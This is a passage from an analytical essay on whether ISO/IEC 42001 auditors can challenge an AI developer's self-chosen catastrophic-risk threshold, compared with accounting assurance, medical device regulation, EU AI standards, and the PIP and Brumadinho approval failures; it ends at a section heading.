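Clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy that is "appropriate to the purpose of the organization". This is narrower than the accreditors' general document on management systems, under which a certified organisation has a policy appropriate to the nature, scale and impacts of its activities. An auditor's grounds for objecting under clause 5.2 therefore depend largely on how the client describes its purpose. If Developer A's stated purpose is to build AI that is safe for humanity, an auditor could fairly ask how a policy that permits a threshold of 1 in 100 is appropriate to that purpose. The question would be harder to ask if the stated purpose were to sell software. Either way, the auditor would be relying on Developer A's own description of itself, and the word "safe" is flexible enough for Developer A to defend the threshold.

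The standard requires top management to review the management system at planned intervals to ensure its "continuing suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" (clause 9.3.1), and requires the organisation to continually improve all three (clause 10.1). An auditor can check that the review took place, covered the required topics and led to decisions. But it's top management that has to judge adequacy, and the managers who approved a loose threshold are unlikely to declare it inadequate a few months later.

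#### Major nonconformities and intended results

A major nonconformity is one that affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results. An auditor might argue that a system with a threshold of 1 in 100 cannot achieve the intended results of AI management, whatever the client wants from it. The standards give this argument some support. For surveillance and recertification audits, ISO/IEC 17021-1 mentions the client's objectives and "the intended results of the respective management system(s)" as if they were separate. According to its scope clause, ISO/IEC 42001 is intended to help organisations develop, provide or use AI systems "responsibly". If responsible development is the intended result, accepting a 1% yearly chance of mass death looks like a failure to achieve it.

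But an auditor needs a nonconformity before grading it "major". The scope clause describes what the standard is for and doesn't impose a duty, so an auditor can't cite "responsibly" as the unfulfilled requirement. The definition becomes useful once the auditor has a valid finding on other grounds. If Developer A's estimates were unreliable, the scale of the possible harm would be a good reason to grade that nonconformity major, which would delay the certificate.

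#### Immediate and significant risk

Clause 9.4.3.2 requires the team leader to report when audit evidence suggests "an immediate and significant risk (e.g. safety)". A risk of mass death is clearly significant, but whether it is immediate is more doubtful. The clause also concerns a risk that is present, whereas Developer A's limit only describes a risk it would be willing to accept. Developer A thinks it is running a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which, spread evenly over the year, is about 1 in 46,000 during an eight-day audit (0.001 × 8/365). A gas leak found during the audit would be a much clearer case for reporting under the clause.

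The word "significant" could fairly be read to include a small chance of an enormous harm, since the clause seems meant for things too serious to leave until the final report. A cautious team leader might well report such a risk. The certification body could then change or terminate the audit, and without a completed audit there would be no certificate. This is as close as the general rules come to letting a certification body end an audit because of danger alone. However, the clause does not make the danger a nonconformity. Developer B has an identical AI system with the same estimated risk, so it would face the same report despite the difference between the two developers' thresholds.

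#### Legal requirements

The wider reading is easiest to defend when the client's risk threshold exceeds a legal or contractual limit. Such a threshold breaks the commitment in the client's own policy, and the client's AI objectives must also take applicable requirements into account (clause 6.2 c). An auditor could record a breach without judging how much risk is too much, because the legislature or the customer would have set the limit.

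### What certifiers' rules and accreditors add

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the client, so an auditor's duty to test the client's risk criteria may instead appear in the rules for certification bodies. The most relevant of these are ISO/IEC 42006 and its older counterpart for information security, ISO/IEC 27006.

The clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 that NABCB reproduces require the certification body, in stage 1, to gain a sufficient understanding of the management system's design in the context of the client's risk assessment and risk management, including the measures the client has defined. This duty starts from the client's assessment, as do the later checks on the client's controls and on whether it follows its own procedures. If the risk threshold is loose, the client needs fewer controls, and the auditor confirms that those are in place.

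The competence rules require the auditors, as a group, to know how to assess and reduce risks, particularly through ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance standard on AI risk management. They must also know good practice on trustworthy AI in the client's industry. Such a team should be able to recognise a shoddy risk assessment, and might also know that other developers in the industry use far stricter limits. But these rules don't make good practice an audit criterion, so an auditor who knows that a limit is unusual still can't record a nonconformity unless the client has failed to meet a requirement.

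ISO/IEC 42006 once seemed likely to say more about what to examine. The marked-up final draft, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), includes an earlier draft's table of contents, which lists a clause called "Specific elements of the AIMS audit" (AIMS stands for AI management system). NABCB's checklist shows the published standard's additions beside the general rules, and it lists none under the heading on conducting audits.

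The current standard for information security certifiers is ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024. The Chartered Quality Institute (CQI), a professional body for quality managers and auditors, explains what changed from the 2015 edition in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*. The rules on conducting audits stayed largely the same. Auditors still have to consider the boundary of the management system, the risk assessment, and the relationship between the risk decision, the treatment plan and the statement of applicability. In CQI's description, a good part of the auditor's task is checking that the documents are consistent. If the client decided that a risk was unacceptable, the plan should treat it, and the statement should list the controls that the plan needs. A careless company could easily fail this check, but the documents can be consistent even if the client's threshold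 for unacceptable risk is loose.

A rule that a client's risk assessment must be "relevant and adequate" would help auditors somewhat more, because they could reject an assessment that left out an obvious threat or used a method unfit for the client's products. But it would still be unclear what the assessment had to be adequate for. If that only meant running the management system, Developer A's assessment might pass, since it gives managers the information they need to apply their own limit. For auditors to reject the limit itself, the rule would have to require adequate *criteria* and specify for whom they must be adequate.

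Accreditors have been willing to consider more than a standard's literal wording, at least on questions of scope. One question to European Accreditation's committee concerned a company that makes both cars and trains but applies its occupational health and safety system only to the cars. The committee accepted that the company could leave out some activities, and expected the certification body to report the justification. But it added that the system should reflect the company's core activities, so a manufacturer couldn't have only its offices certified. In another answer, about suppliers whose products might not count as medical devices, the committee told certification bodies to examine critically a client's reasons for not applying parts of the standard, and to avoid certifying where there are signs that a client uses the standard "only [to] pretend compliance".

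A supporter of the wider reading could argue from these answers that if an auditor may refuse a certificate to a company that only pretends to comply, the auditor may also refuse one to a company whose threshold is so loose that its risk management is a pretence. In an extreme case, this seems right. A developer that adjusted its limit after every assessment so that the result was always acceptable would be pretending to have a limit. But Developer A has a real limit, would reject a risk of 1 in 20, and says openly in its documents what risk it will accept. The committee also published its answers for information, and says that certifiers shouldn't use them as official guidance. The answers concern which activities a standard applies to, and none of those described here deals with a risk threshold.

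### Auditing Developer A

On the narrow reading, the audit of Developer A is fairly simple. The auditor confirms that the limit exists, that the process is consistent with the policy, that staff made the comparison, and that the right manager accepted the residual risk. On the wider reading, the auditor also questions Developer A about the basis for its estimate, the consequences for the public, how it treats outside demands, and what its stated purpose means. This audit is much harder, and a careless developer might fail it. A developer that has worked through these matters carefully passes on either reading and keeps its limit of 1 in 100.

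Writing out the findings makes this clearer. Each finding in the table below assumes that the auditor has discovered a further fault at Developer A. The last column gives one way Developer A could correct the fault without changing its limit, although the auditor could not suggest it.

| Evidence | Requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | A correction that leaves the limit at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk register gives the cost of a catastrophe to the company, and no consequences for the public | 6.1.2 d | Assess and record the consequences for the public |
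| Two assessments of the same AI system gave 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 30, and nobody can explain why | 6.1.2 b | Improve the method and repeat the assessment |
| Staff compared ten scenarios with the limit one at a time, though the limit applies to all of them together | 6.1.2 e | Add up the scenarios, and treat the risk if the total is too high |
| The impact assessment found a serious misuse that the risk assessment never considers | 6.1.4 | Include the misuse in the risk assessment |
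| No manager approved the residual risk of catastrophe | 6.1.3 | Obtain the approval |
| The policy promises a limit of 1 in 10,000, and risk assessments use 1 in 100 | 6.1.2 a | Rewrite the policy |

These findings could do a lot of good. If each of the ten scenarios had a yearly chance of 1 in 200 and they were independent, each would fall below the limit on its own, but the chance of at least one occurring in a year would be about 4.9% (1 − 0.995¹⁰), nearly five times the limit. An auditor who caught that error could hold Developer A to its own limit and so force it to add safeguards to a dangerous AI system.

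The finding that the auditor could not record would look something like this:

> **Nonconformity:** The organisation accepts a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 1 in 100. This is too high for the people exposed.
> **Evidence:** Risk criteria, approved version; interview with the head of risk.
> **Requirement not fulfilled:**

The last line is blank because ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause that the auditor could enter there. Clause 6.1.2 b, on valid results, applies to the risk estimate rather than the limit on acceptable risk. To cite clause 5.2, the auditor would have to show that the policy was inappropriate to Developer A's purpose, which is different from showing that the risk criteria were too lax.

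Developer B has the same AI system and the same risk estimate, but the estimate is far above its own threshold. If Developer B has held the system back while it works on safeguards, it can pass the audit. If it has released the system and done nothing about the risk, the auditor can record a nonconformity, probably a major one. Developer B's managers might try to avoid this by formally accepting the residual risk. Clause 6.1.3 requires their approval for this but doesn't expressly require the residual risk to be below the threshold, so the outcome may depend on whether Developer B's own procedures allow exceptions. The developer with the stricter limit therefore risks losing its certificate over a system that the other may run without objection. It could fix this by making the system safer, but raising its limit to match Developer A's would be cheaper.

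An auditor troubled by Developer A's limit can still record an opportunity for improvement, such as comparing the limit with the expectations of the people exposed to the risk. NABCB's checklist says certification bodies can add value this way without becoming consultants, provided that they don't recommend specific solutions. The *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 27006:2020 + ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2021), a Philippine accreditation checklist, gives the same condition for information security auditors. Developer A may ignore the suggestion and still get its certificate.

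The certification body can also decline Developer A's application at the start, as long as it gives reasons. It may have a financial motive to do so. ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to hold insurance or an equivalent against personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to its clients' turnover. According to a note, the clients' AI systems affect how much damage the certification body could face. But the same note restricts the liability to damage arising from non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. If a lax limit complies with the standard, both the insurer and the certification body have less reason to worry about it.

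The remaining option is to give the auditor a requirement to cite. Clause 9.2.1.4 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists what the audit criteria must include but doesn't rule out others. The certification body establishes the criteria after discussion with the client, and the rules repeatedly allow for a "normative document" other than a management system standard. If somebody published one that capped the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000,000, a certification body could audit against it alongside ISO/IEC 42001, and the auditor could cite the cap. Developer A would have little reason to apply for that audit unless a customer or a law required it.

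## How do other assurance rules treat criteria chosen by the audited party?

Accountants have to judge a client's criteria before they use them, and must normally refuse the work if the criteria are unsuitable. ISO/IEC 42001 audits have no such step. Three other sets of rules fall between these two. Bodies that validate or verify claims get their requirements from whoever runs the programme. Assessors of medical devices can test a manufacturer's criteria against the law. Under the European standards for AI, developers are expected to have evidence for their criteria, but often no outsider has to look at it before the product is sold.

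None of these rules gives a figure for acceptable risk. They differ in whether an assessor could object to Developer A's limit of 1 in 100 a year, and on what grounds.

### Accountants' assurance

Accountants check many things besides financial statements, such as carbon emissions or the controls at a data centre. The international standard for this work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter". If an accountant reported on the risk from Developer A's AI system, the risk would be the subject matter and the limit of 1 in 100 would be a criterion.

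Before accepting a job, the accountant must check that the criteria are suitable for the circumstances and will be available to the intended users of the report (ISAE 3000, paragraph 24). If they aren't, and the client won't change them, the accountant must decline unless the law requires them to accept (paragraph 25). The report on work accepted under that exception may not refer to ISAE 3000. The accountant must check suitability again when planning the work (paragraph 41). An accountant who later discovers that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. If they continue, they must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give any (paragraph 43).

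Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

| Characteristic | What IAASB expects of the criteria | Developer A's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | They produce information that helps the intended users make decisions | Passes if users see the figure |
| Completeness | They omit no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | Passes if it covers every route to catastrophe |
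| Reliability | Different practitioners can use them in similar circumstances with reasonably consistent results | Probably passes |
| Neutrality | They produce information free from bias | Doubtful |
| Understandability | They produce information that the intended users can understand | Passes |

The accountant decides how much weight to give each characteristic. The IAASB also rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so a developer that promised only to keep its risks "reasonable" might have trouble meeting this requirement. Developer A's limit is specific enough to avoid that problem.

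Completeness is the best defence against selective criteria. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed an AI system that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They applied two of its six dimensions, reliability and fairness, and after improvements the system satisfied both. They didn't have time to assess other dimensions that also carried medium risk, but they disclose this, so nobody is misled. If a company made the same selection and announced only that its system had passed, an accountant should object that the missing dimensions could change a reader's mind. Developer A's limit would be incomplete in the same way if it covered engineered pandemics but not loss of control over AI.

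Judging criteria by their reliability can favour a lax limit. Suppose several competent teams estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe from the same AI system at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000,000. Every team would pass the system under Developer A's limit of 1 in 100, but only some would pass it under Developer B's limit of 1 in 1,000,000. An accountant could conclude that the stricter limit is the less reliable criterion, only because it falls within the range of the teams' estimates.

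The best argument against Developer A is that its criterion may not be neutral. Developer A profits from releasing the system and chose the limit itself, and the limit is ten times higher than its own estimate of the risk. An accountant might reasonably suspect that the criterion biases the result towards "acceptable". But the IAASB asks for freedom from bias "as appropriate in the engagement circumstances", and Developer A could reply that it fixed the limit before it made the estimate and that the report only compares the two numbers. That comparison would be fair even if the limit was far too high.

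#### Criteria that the client wrote

The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from the law, or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process and addresses what users need to know. It doesn't presume this of criteria designed for a particular engagement, which are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads the intended users. The IAASB considers it desirable for the users or the party hiring the accountant to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. Without that acknowledgement, the accountant may have more work.

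The engagement also needs a "rational purpose". To judge this, the accountant may consider who selected the criteria and how much room the criteria leave for bias. A rational purpose is more likely if the intended users helped to choose them. The accountant may also consider whether the report will probably reach people beyond its intended users, and whether the client wants to attach the accountant's name to something inappropriate. An accountant who followed this guidance would ask Developer A, for example, whether anyone outside the company had a say in the limit and whether the report will appear on the company's website under a headline about safety.

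South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, has published separate guidance on these preconditions, *SAAEPS 1* (2018). It helps accountants decide whether a sustainability engagement has a rational purpose and suitable criteria, and how to document that decision. Sustainability is a useful comparison because companies often choose their own targets there too. In an IAASB example, an accountant reporting on a few programmes with good environmental results may need to consider whether the company has left out more significant programmes with worse results.

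### Reports on controls

Accountants also report on the controls at companies that provide services to other companies. ISAE 3402 covers services that affect customers' financial reporting, such as payroll processing. SOC 2, an American type of report, covers matters such as security and confidentiality, and is common among cloud and software companies. Under both, the audited company usually writes part of the criteria it is judged against.

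A payroll processor typically sets its own control objectives, for example that salaries go only to current employees, and describes the controls that achieve them. Under ISAE 3402 the auditor must test the controls and also evaluate whether the objectives are reasonable in the circumstances. This check on the client's choices works because everyone knows what the report is for. Customers need their accounts to be right, so an objective that ignored payments to invented employees would be inadequate. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, adapts the five characteristics to such work by linking completeness to "the fair description of systems and controls in operation".

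For SOC 2, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The audited company chooses which categories to include besides security, and makes its own commitments to customers. The auditor reports on whether the company's controls give reasonable assurance, based on the published criteria, that it meets those commitments.

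The commitments can vary enormously in strictness. A cloud provider that promises to be available 99% of the time allows itself about 88 hours offline a year (0.01 × 8,760), while one that promises 99.999% allows itself about five minutes. Both could get a clean SOC 2 report. But each report has to describe the provider's principal commitments, so a customer who reads both can tell the two providers apart, whereas someone who reads the two developers' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can't tell the developers apart.

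Neither kind of report would suit Developer A's limit well. ISAE 3402 is about customers' accounts, and SOC 2 has no category for harm to the public. A SOC 2 report could cover how well Developer A protects its AI model from theft, which matters if a thief could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Developer A would need a separate engagement under ISAE 3000 for a report on the limit itself, and the accountant would have to work through the five characteristics without a shared purpose as clear as getting the payroll right.

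### Validation and verification

ISO/IEC 17029 sets rules for bodies that check claims. Verification tests whether a claim about the past is true, and validation tests whether a claim about the future is plausible. In greenhouse gas reporting, for example, a verifier might check a factory's reported emissions for last year, and a validator might check how much carbon dioxide a planned wind farm is expected to save.

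Developer A could ask for either service. It might claim that its staff compared every risk estimate last year with the limit of 1 in 100, and a verifier could check the records. Or it might claim that the yearly chance of catastrophe from its next AI system will stay below 1 in 100. A validator could examine the data, assumptions and method behind that claim and decide whether it was plausible, but couldn't establish it as a fact.

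Developer A would find this easier than Developer B, because a claim to be below 1 in 100 needs much less evidence than a claim to be below 1 in 1,000,000. But the body's statement has to identify the claim it covers, so anyone who read both statements would see that Developer A had claimed much less.

Whether anybody judges the limit depends on the programme, meaning the rules and requirements for one kind of claim. ISO/IEC 17029 is a general standard, and a body needs a programme to apply it. ISO/IEC's draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, a guide to designing such programmes, has separate sections on specified requirements and on the scheme owner's responsibilities. It also treats management system certification and validation or verification as different kinds of scheme, in separate annexes. The programme's owner decides how strict to be before the validator starts work. If the owner of a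 programme for AI risk set a maximum of 1 in 1,000,000, Developer A's claim would fail. If the owner accepted any limit that a client declared, the validator would test the claim without judging the limit.

Validation statements borrow some of their language from accounting, which can confuse readers. Someone asked the ISO working group responsible for ISO 14064-3, the standard for checking greenhouse gas claims, whether a validation can provide assurance at all, and noted that ISO/IEC 17029 and the related ISO 14065 define "level of assurance" differently. The group replied that it had drawn on financial accounting standards and that ISAE 3000 had strongly influenced its understanding of assurance. So the word "assurance" in a validation statement doesn't necessarily mean that someone has applied an accountant's full suitability test.

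### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer, as ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to the developer. But it has much more detailed requirements for how the manufacturer sets that level. Top management must define and document a policy for setting the risk acceptability criteria. The policy must ensure that the criteria are based on applicable regulations and relevant international standards, and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns.

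Each device then has a risk management plan that contains its criteria, which must include criteria for accepting risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Developer A's only criterion is a limit on yearly probability, which it couldn't apply if its experts decided that they couldn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Under ISO 14971, the lack of a criterion for that case would be a gap in the plan, and an assessor could point it out without any opinion about what the limit should be.

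In the EU, most devices that carry more than a low risk need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess them. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews technical documentation, which includes the risk management plan, the evaluation of residual risk and the clinical evidence of benefit. It reviews this documentation for every device in the highest risk class, and for a sample of devices in the classes below. (A review of documents has its own weaknesses, as a scandal over French breast implants showed.)

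A notified body assesses devices against the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and following ISO 14971 is only a means of meeting it. The regulation requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety, taking into account the state of the art. Suppose that Developer A made medical devices and accepted a 1 in 100 chance each year that a fault would kill the patient. That might be defensible for a heart pump if most of the patients would otherwise die within months, but it would be indefensible for a hearing aid. A notified body could reject the hearing aid even if Developer A had followed its own policy perfectly, because the regulation sets a requirement for acceptable risk, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor doesn't have.

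The manufacturer also has to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Even if the heart pump's estimated risk was 1 in 1,000, ten times below the manufacturer's limit, the manufacturer would still have to add a simple safeguard that could halve the risk with no downside for the patient. A lax limit is therefore less harmful, because the manufacturer can't stop reducing risk just because it has met the limit.

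Some of this would be hard to transfer to catastrophic AI risk. A heart patient receives the benefit of a pump and bears its risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used the system. Notified bodies can compare a new pump with older ones, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes. But neither difference rules out the basic arrangement, in which the manufacturer proposes criteria and an outsider checks the result against a legal duty to the people exposed.

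### The European standards for AI

The EU's AI Act, which borrows heavily from product safety law, imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to help providers meet these duties. Two of these standards are relevant to who sets the criteria, and only one of the two is finished.

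#### The draft on risk management

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* presents the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, a standard that is still unfinished. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 has almost the same sentence about manufacturers, and the draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971.

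ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk criteria in a few lines. The draft has several pages on them:

- Clause 4.2.2 concerns the provider's policy for establishing the criteria.
- Clause 4.4.1 contains general requirements for the criteria.
- Clause 4.4.2 sets out a process for establishing and updating the criteria for residual risk.
- Clause 4.4.3 sets out a process for the criteria for overall residual risk, which is what remains when the provider considers all the risks together.
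- Annex D concerns objective evidence about how the provider established its criteria.

Developer A would need a policy that explains how it sets limits such as 1 in 100, a process for arriving at this one, and a way of judging its risks in combination. A developer that compared ten scenarios with its limit one at a time would also have to assess their combined risk. Annex D is informative, so it gives guidance but adds no requirements. However, iTeh Standards' text defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", so an assessor could presumably expect records of how the developer reached its limit as well as a signed statement of the figure.

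The draft is also clearer about whose risks it covers. It defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and it isn't intended for managing the risks that organisations face. It therefore doesn't cover a missed sales target, which ISO/IEC 42001 would count as a risk. A note in the draft describes consultation as useful for considering different views when a provider defines its criteria.

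The draft's definition of acceptable risk is probably the most useful part for an assessor who objects to Developer A's limit. A risk is acceptable if it is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". An assessor could ask what evidence Developer A has that society accepts a 1 in 100 chance of mass death every year. The definition isn't itself a requirement, but it determines the meaning of any requirement that uses the term, and clause 10 covers the evaluation of overall residual risk. Developer A would reply that the draft sets no risk levels and that it has followed the process. I expect an assessor would do better with this text than with ISO/IEC 42001, but it's far from certain that the assessor would win.

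The draft's wording may still change. The German public enquiry ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards lists March 2027 as the publication date.

The AI Act imposes a duty much like the one for medical devices. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who makes that judgement.

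#### The standard on quality management

The finished standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the AI Act and a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17, which requires such a system. The draft version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. EN 18286 takes its criteria mainly from the law, whereas much of what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks comes from the client's own policy and objectives, though that client must also commit to obeying the law.

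In a webinar for companies, the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026) described EN 18286 as structured around Article 17 rather than the usual logic of management system standards. It also found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that corresponds to the compliance strategy Article 17 requires. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified developer can probably reuse some of its work. But Autischer and colleagues note that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't automatically mean compliance with the Act.

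Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the European Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal. CEPA explains that companies that follow a recognised standard are presumed to comply with the law. But the Commission said in its request for the standards that this presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard, or part of one, covers.

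The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each harmonised standard and publishes the reference only if the assessment is positive. So a public authority judges the rules for setting criteria, but not the criteria each provider sets. If the Commission recognised prEN 18228 in its present form, Developer A could follow the process, keep its limit of 1 in 100 and benefit from the presumption of conformity. A regulator who thought the limit too lax would have to rebut that presumption.

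#### Who would check

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, the provider assesses its own conformity without a notified body. Some biometric systems are exceptions, as are products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. Otherwise, the evidence for a provider's criteria could stay in its files until a market surveillance authority asked for it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, some of them until 2028.

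These rules might not cover Developer A's catastrophic risk, because they apply to AI systems with a high-risk use. The most capable general-purpose models have separate duties and their own code of practice.

### Would a suitability test catch a lax limit?

If certification bodies had to apply the accountants' suitability test to a client's risk criteria, Developer A might well pass. The test's five characteristics mostly concern the quality of the information that a criterion produces, and a lax criterion can produce excellent information. For example, a speed limit of 300 km/h in a village is easy to understand, covers every vehicle and gives the same result whoever measures the speed, but it is far too high to be safe.

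The rule against misleading reports would do more. An accountant could word the conclusion about Developer A in at least two ways:

> The developer keeps the risk of catastrophe at an acceptable level.

> The developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, which is below the limit of 1 in 100 a year it set for itself.

Most readers would take the shorter version to mean that somebody other than the developer found the risk acceptable, so an accountant who foresaw this couldn't properly issue it. The longer version is accurate, and by disclosing Developer A's lax limit, it gives an insurer or a government official the information they need to object. Developer A could still keep that limit.

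An accountant could also refuse the work because the criterion lacks relevance. If the intended users want to know whether the risk is tolerable, a comparison with Developer A's own limit doesn't help them much. Naming only its investors as the intended users may not solve Developer A's problem, because under ISAE 3000 the intended users are the people the accountant *expects* to use the report. If Developer A plans to publish the report, the accountant should expect members of the public to use it.

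Developer A could avoid this problem by hiring the accountant to report on whether its management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard would then be the criterion, and the limit of 1 in 100 would become part of the subject matter. Because ISO is a recognised body of experts with a formal process, the accountant could presume that its standard was suitable, unless something indicated otherwise or the standard didn't address what the users needed to know. A sceptical accountant might refuse on those grounds, but would need some confidence to call an international standard unsuitable.

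Certification bodies would find this harder to do, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 already counts the client's documents among the audit criteria. A suitability test added to those rules would therefore apply directly to the client's limit. But the main benefit would come only if the rules also made the limit available to readers, for instance by requiring the certification body to print it on the certificate.

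## What went wrong when outsiders relied on third-party approval?

Making a risk limit stricter, or printing it on the certificate, helps only where the limit is the problem. Of three well-known failures of third-party approval, that was arguably true only of the mining dam at Brumadinho in Brazil, which collapsed a few months after an assessor declared it stable on a very thin margin of safety. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with silicone that it had hidden from its assessor. The American credit bureau Equifax held a security certificate when hackers stole the data of 143 million people, and customers could easily have overestimated what the certificate covered.

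None of the three approvals was a certificate for AI. Equifax's was the most like ISO/IEC 42001, because it covered a management system and left the risk criteria to the client. The PIP approval was a legal condition for selling implants, and the Brumadinho declaration covered the physical state of one dam. People remember these cases because they ended badly, so they show how approval can fail but not how often.

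### PIP breast implants

#### What TÜV Rheinland approved

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed approval from a notified body to sell its implants in the EU. It chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland. EU Directive 93/42 on medical devices set the requirements, and PIP's own documents described how it would meet them, including which silicone gel it would use.

TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced the visits in advance. It did not test finished implants or review PIP's purchasing records. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits, so the auditors saw a factory that appeared to follow its approved procedures.

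French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, and the manufacturer, PIP, became insolvent (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). A court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013. Because the company had no money left, many patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

The purchasing records could have exposed the fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory makes 100,000 implants a year and each needs 300 grams of gel, so it has to buy about 30 tonnes a year. If its invoices show only 5 tonnes of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else. An auditor could do this calculation in an afternoon without knowing any chemistry, but would first need a reason to ask for the invoices.

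#### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body, and the EU court answered in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

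The court held that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records (European Court of Justice press release, 2017). But if there are signs that a device may not conform, the body must take all the measures necessary to fulfil its duties under the directive (Wery, *Dispositif médical non conforme*, 2017). The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had similarly said that a body with notice of a possible defect must find out whether its certification can stand (European Court of Justice, 2016).

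The ruling is a reasonable reading of a directive that allowed surprise visits but did not require them. However, it obliges a notified body to do less when a manufacturer is better at concealment, because the body must investigate further only after it has seen signs of trouble. It will see fewer signs if it announces its visits and does not check the invoices.

Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, report that the court also found the notified body's work is meant to protect end users, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages directly. Without the finding about end users, TÜV Rheinland could have argued that it owed duties only to PIP, because the manufacturer pays for the assessment.

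#### What national courts did with it

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Mrs Schmitt's claim in June 2017. It found no breach of duty because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland cause to make surprise visits or inspect records. In February 2020, in another patient's case, the same court held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients under German tort law, and sent the case back to a lower court. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A patient's chance of compensation for the same fraud therefore depended partly on where she sued.

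Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, also consider what the ruling means for private standards and certification in EU law more widely. The ruling doesn't apply directly to ISO/IEC 42001, because the directive gave TÜV Rheinland a public task, whereas companies usually seek ISO/IEC 42001 certificates voluntarily. A stranger harmed by such a company's AI would need another basis for a claim against the certification body.

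EU legislators responded to the scandal by changing how notified bodies inspect manufacturers. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months after the Schmitt ruling, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the devices or from the production process. Both measures are aimed at concealment. A stricter rule about silicone would have made little difference, because PIP was already breaking the existing one.

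### The Brumadinho dam

#### What TÜV SÜD declared

The dam at the Córrego do Feijão mine, near Brumadinho, was 86 metres high and held back 11.7 million cubic metres of tailings, the wet waste from processing iron ore. Its builders had raised it in stages by the upstream method, in which each new dike rests partly on the waste behind the last one. This method is cheap, but it makes the dam's strength depend on the strength of the waste.

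The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Its assessor was the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland. The subsidiary declared the dam stable on 13 June and 26 September 2018, according to a Vale statement in Cleber Toledo's *Vale anuncia plano para novo padrão de segurança nas barragens*. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 if two unborn children are included, as the victims' families do.

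TÜV SÜD had found many problems at the dam. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019) describes the 126-page audit that TÜV SÜD sent to Vale in August 2018. Cows had damaged most of the internal drainage tubes, some drains had siphons installed upside down, and there were signs of erosion inside the dam. Earlier audits had listed these faults, but Vale still hadn't corrected them. Many water-pressure readings were missing or impossible, with some putting the water above the surface of the dam. The tilt instruments had produced no usable data.

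TÜV SÜD concluded that the dam was stable and recommended repairs, better data and more monitoring. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2019), the audit found that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability.

#### How thin the margin was

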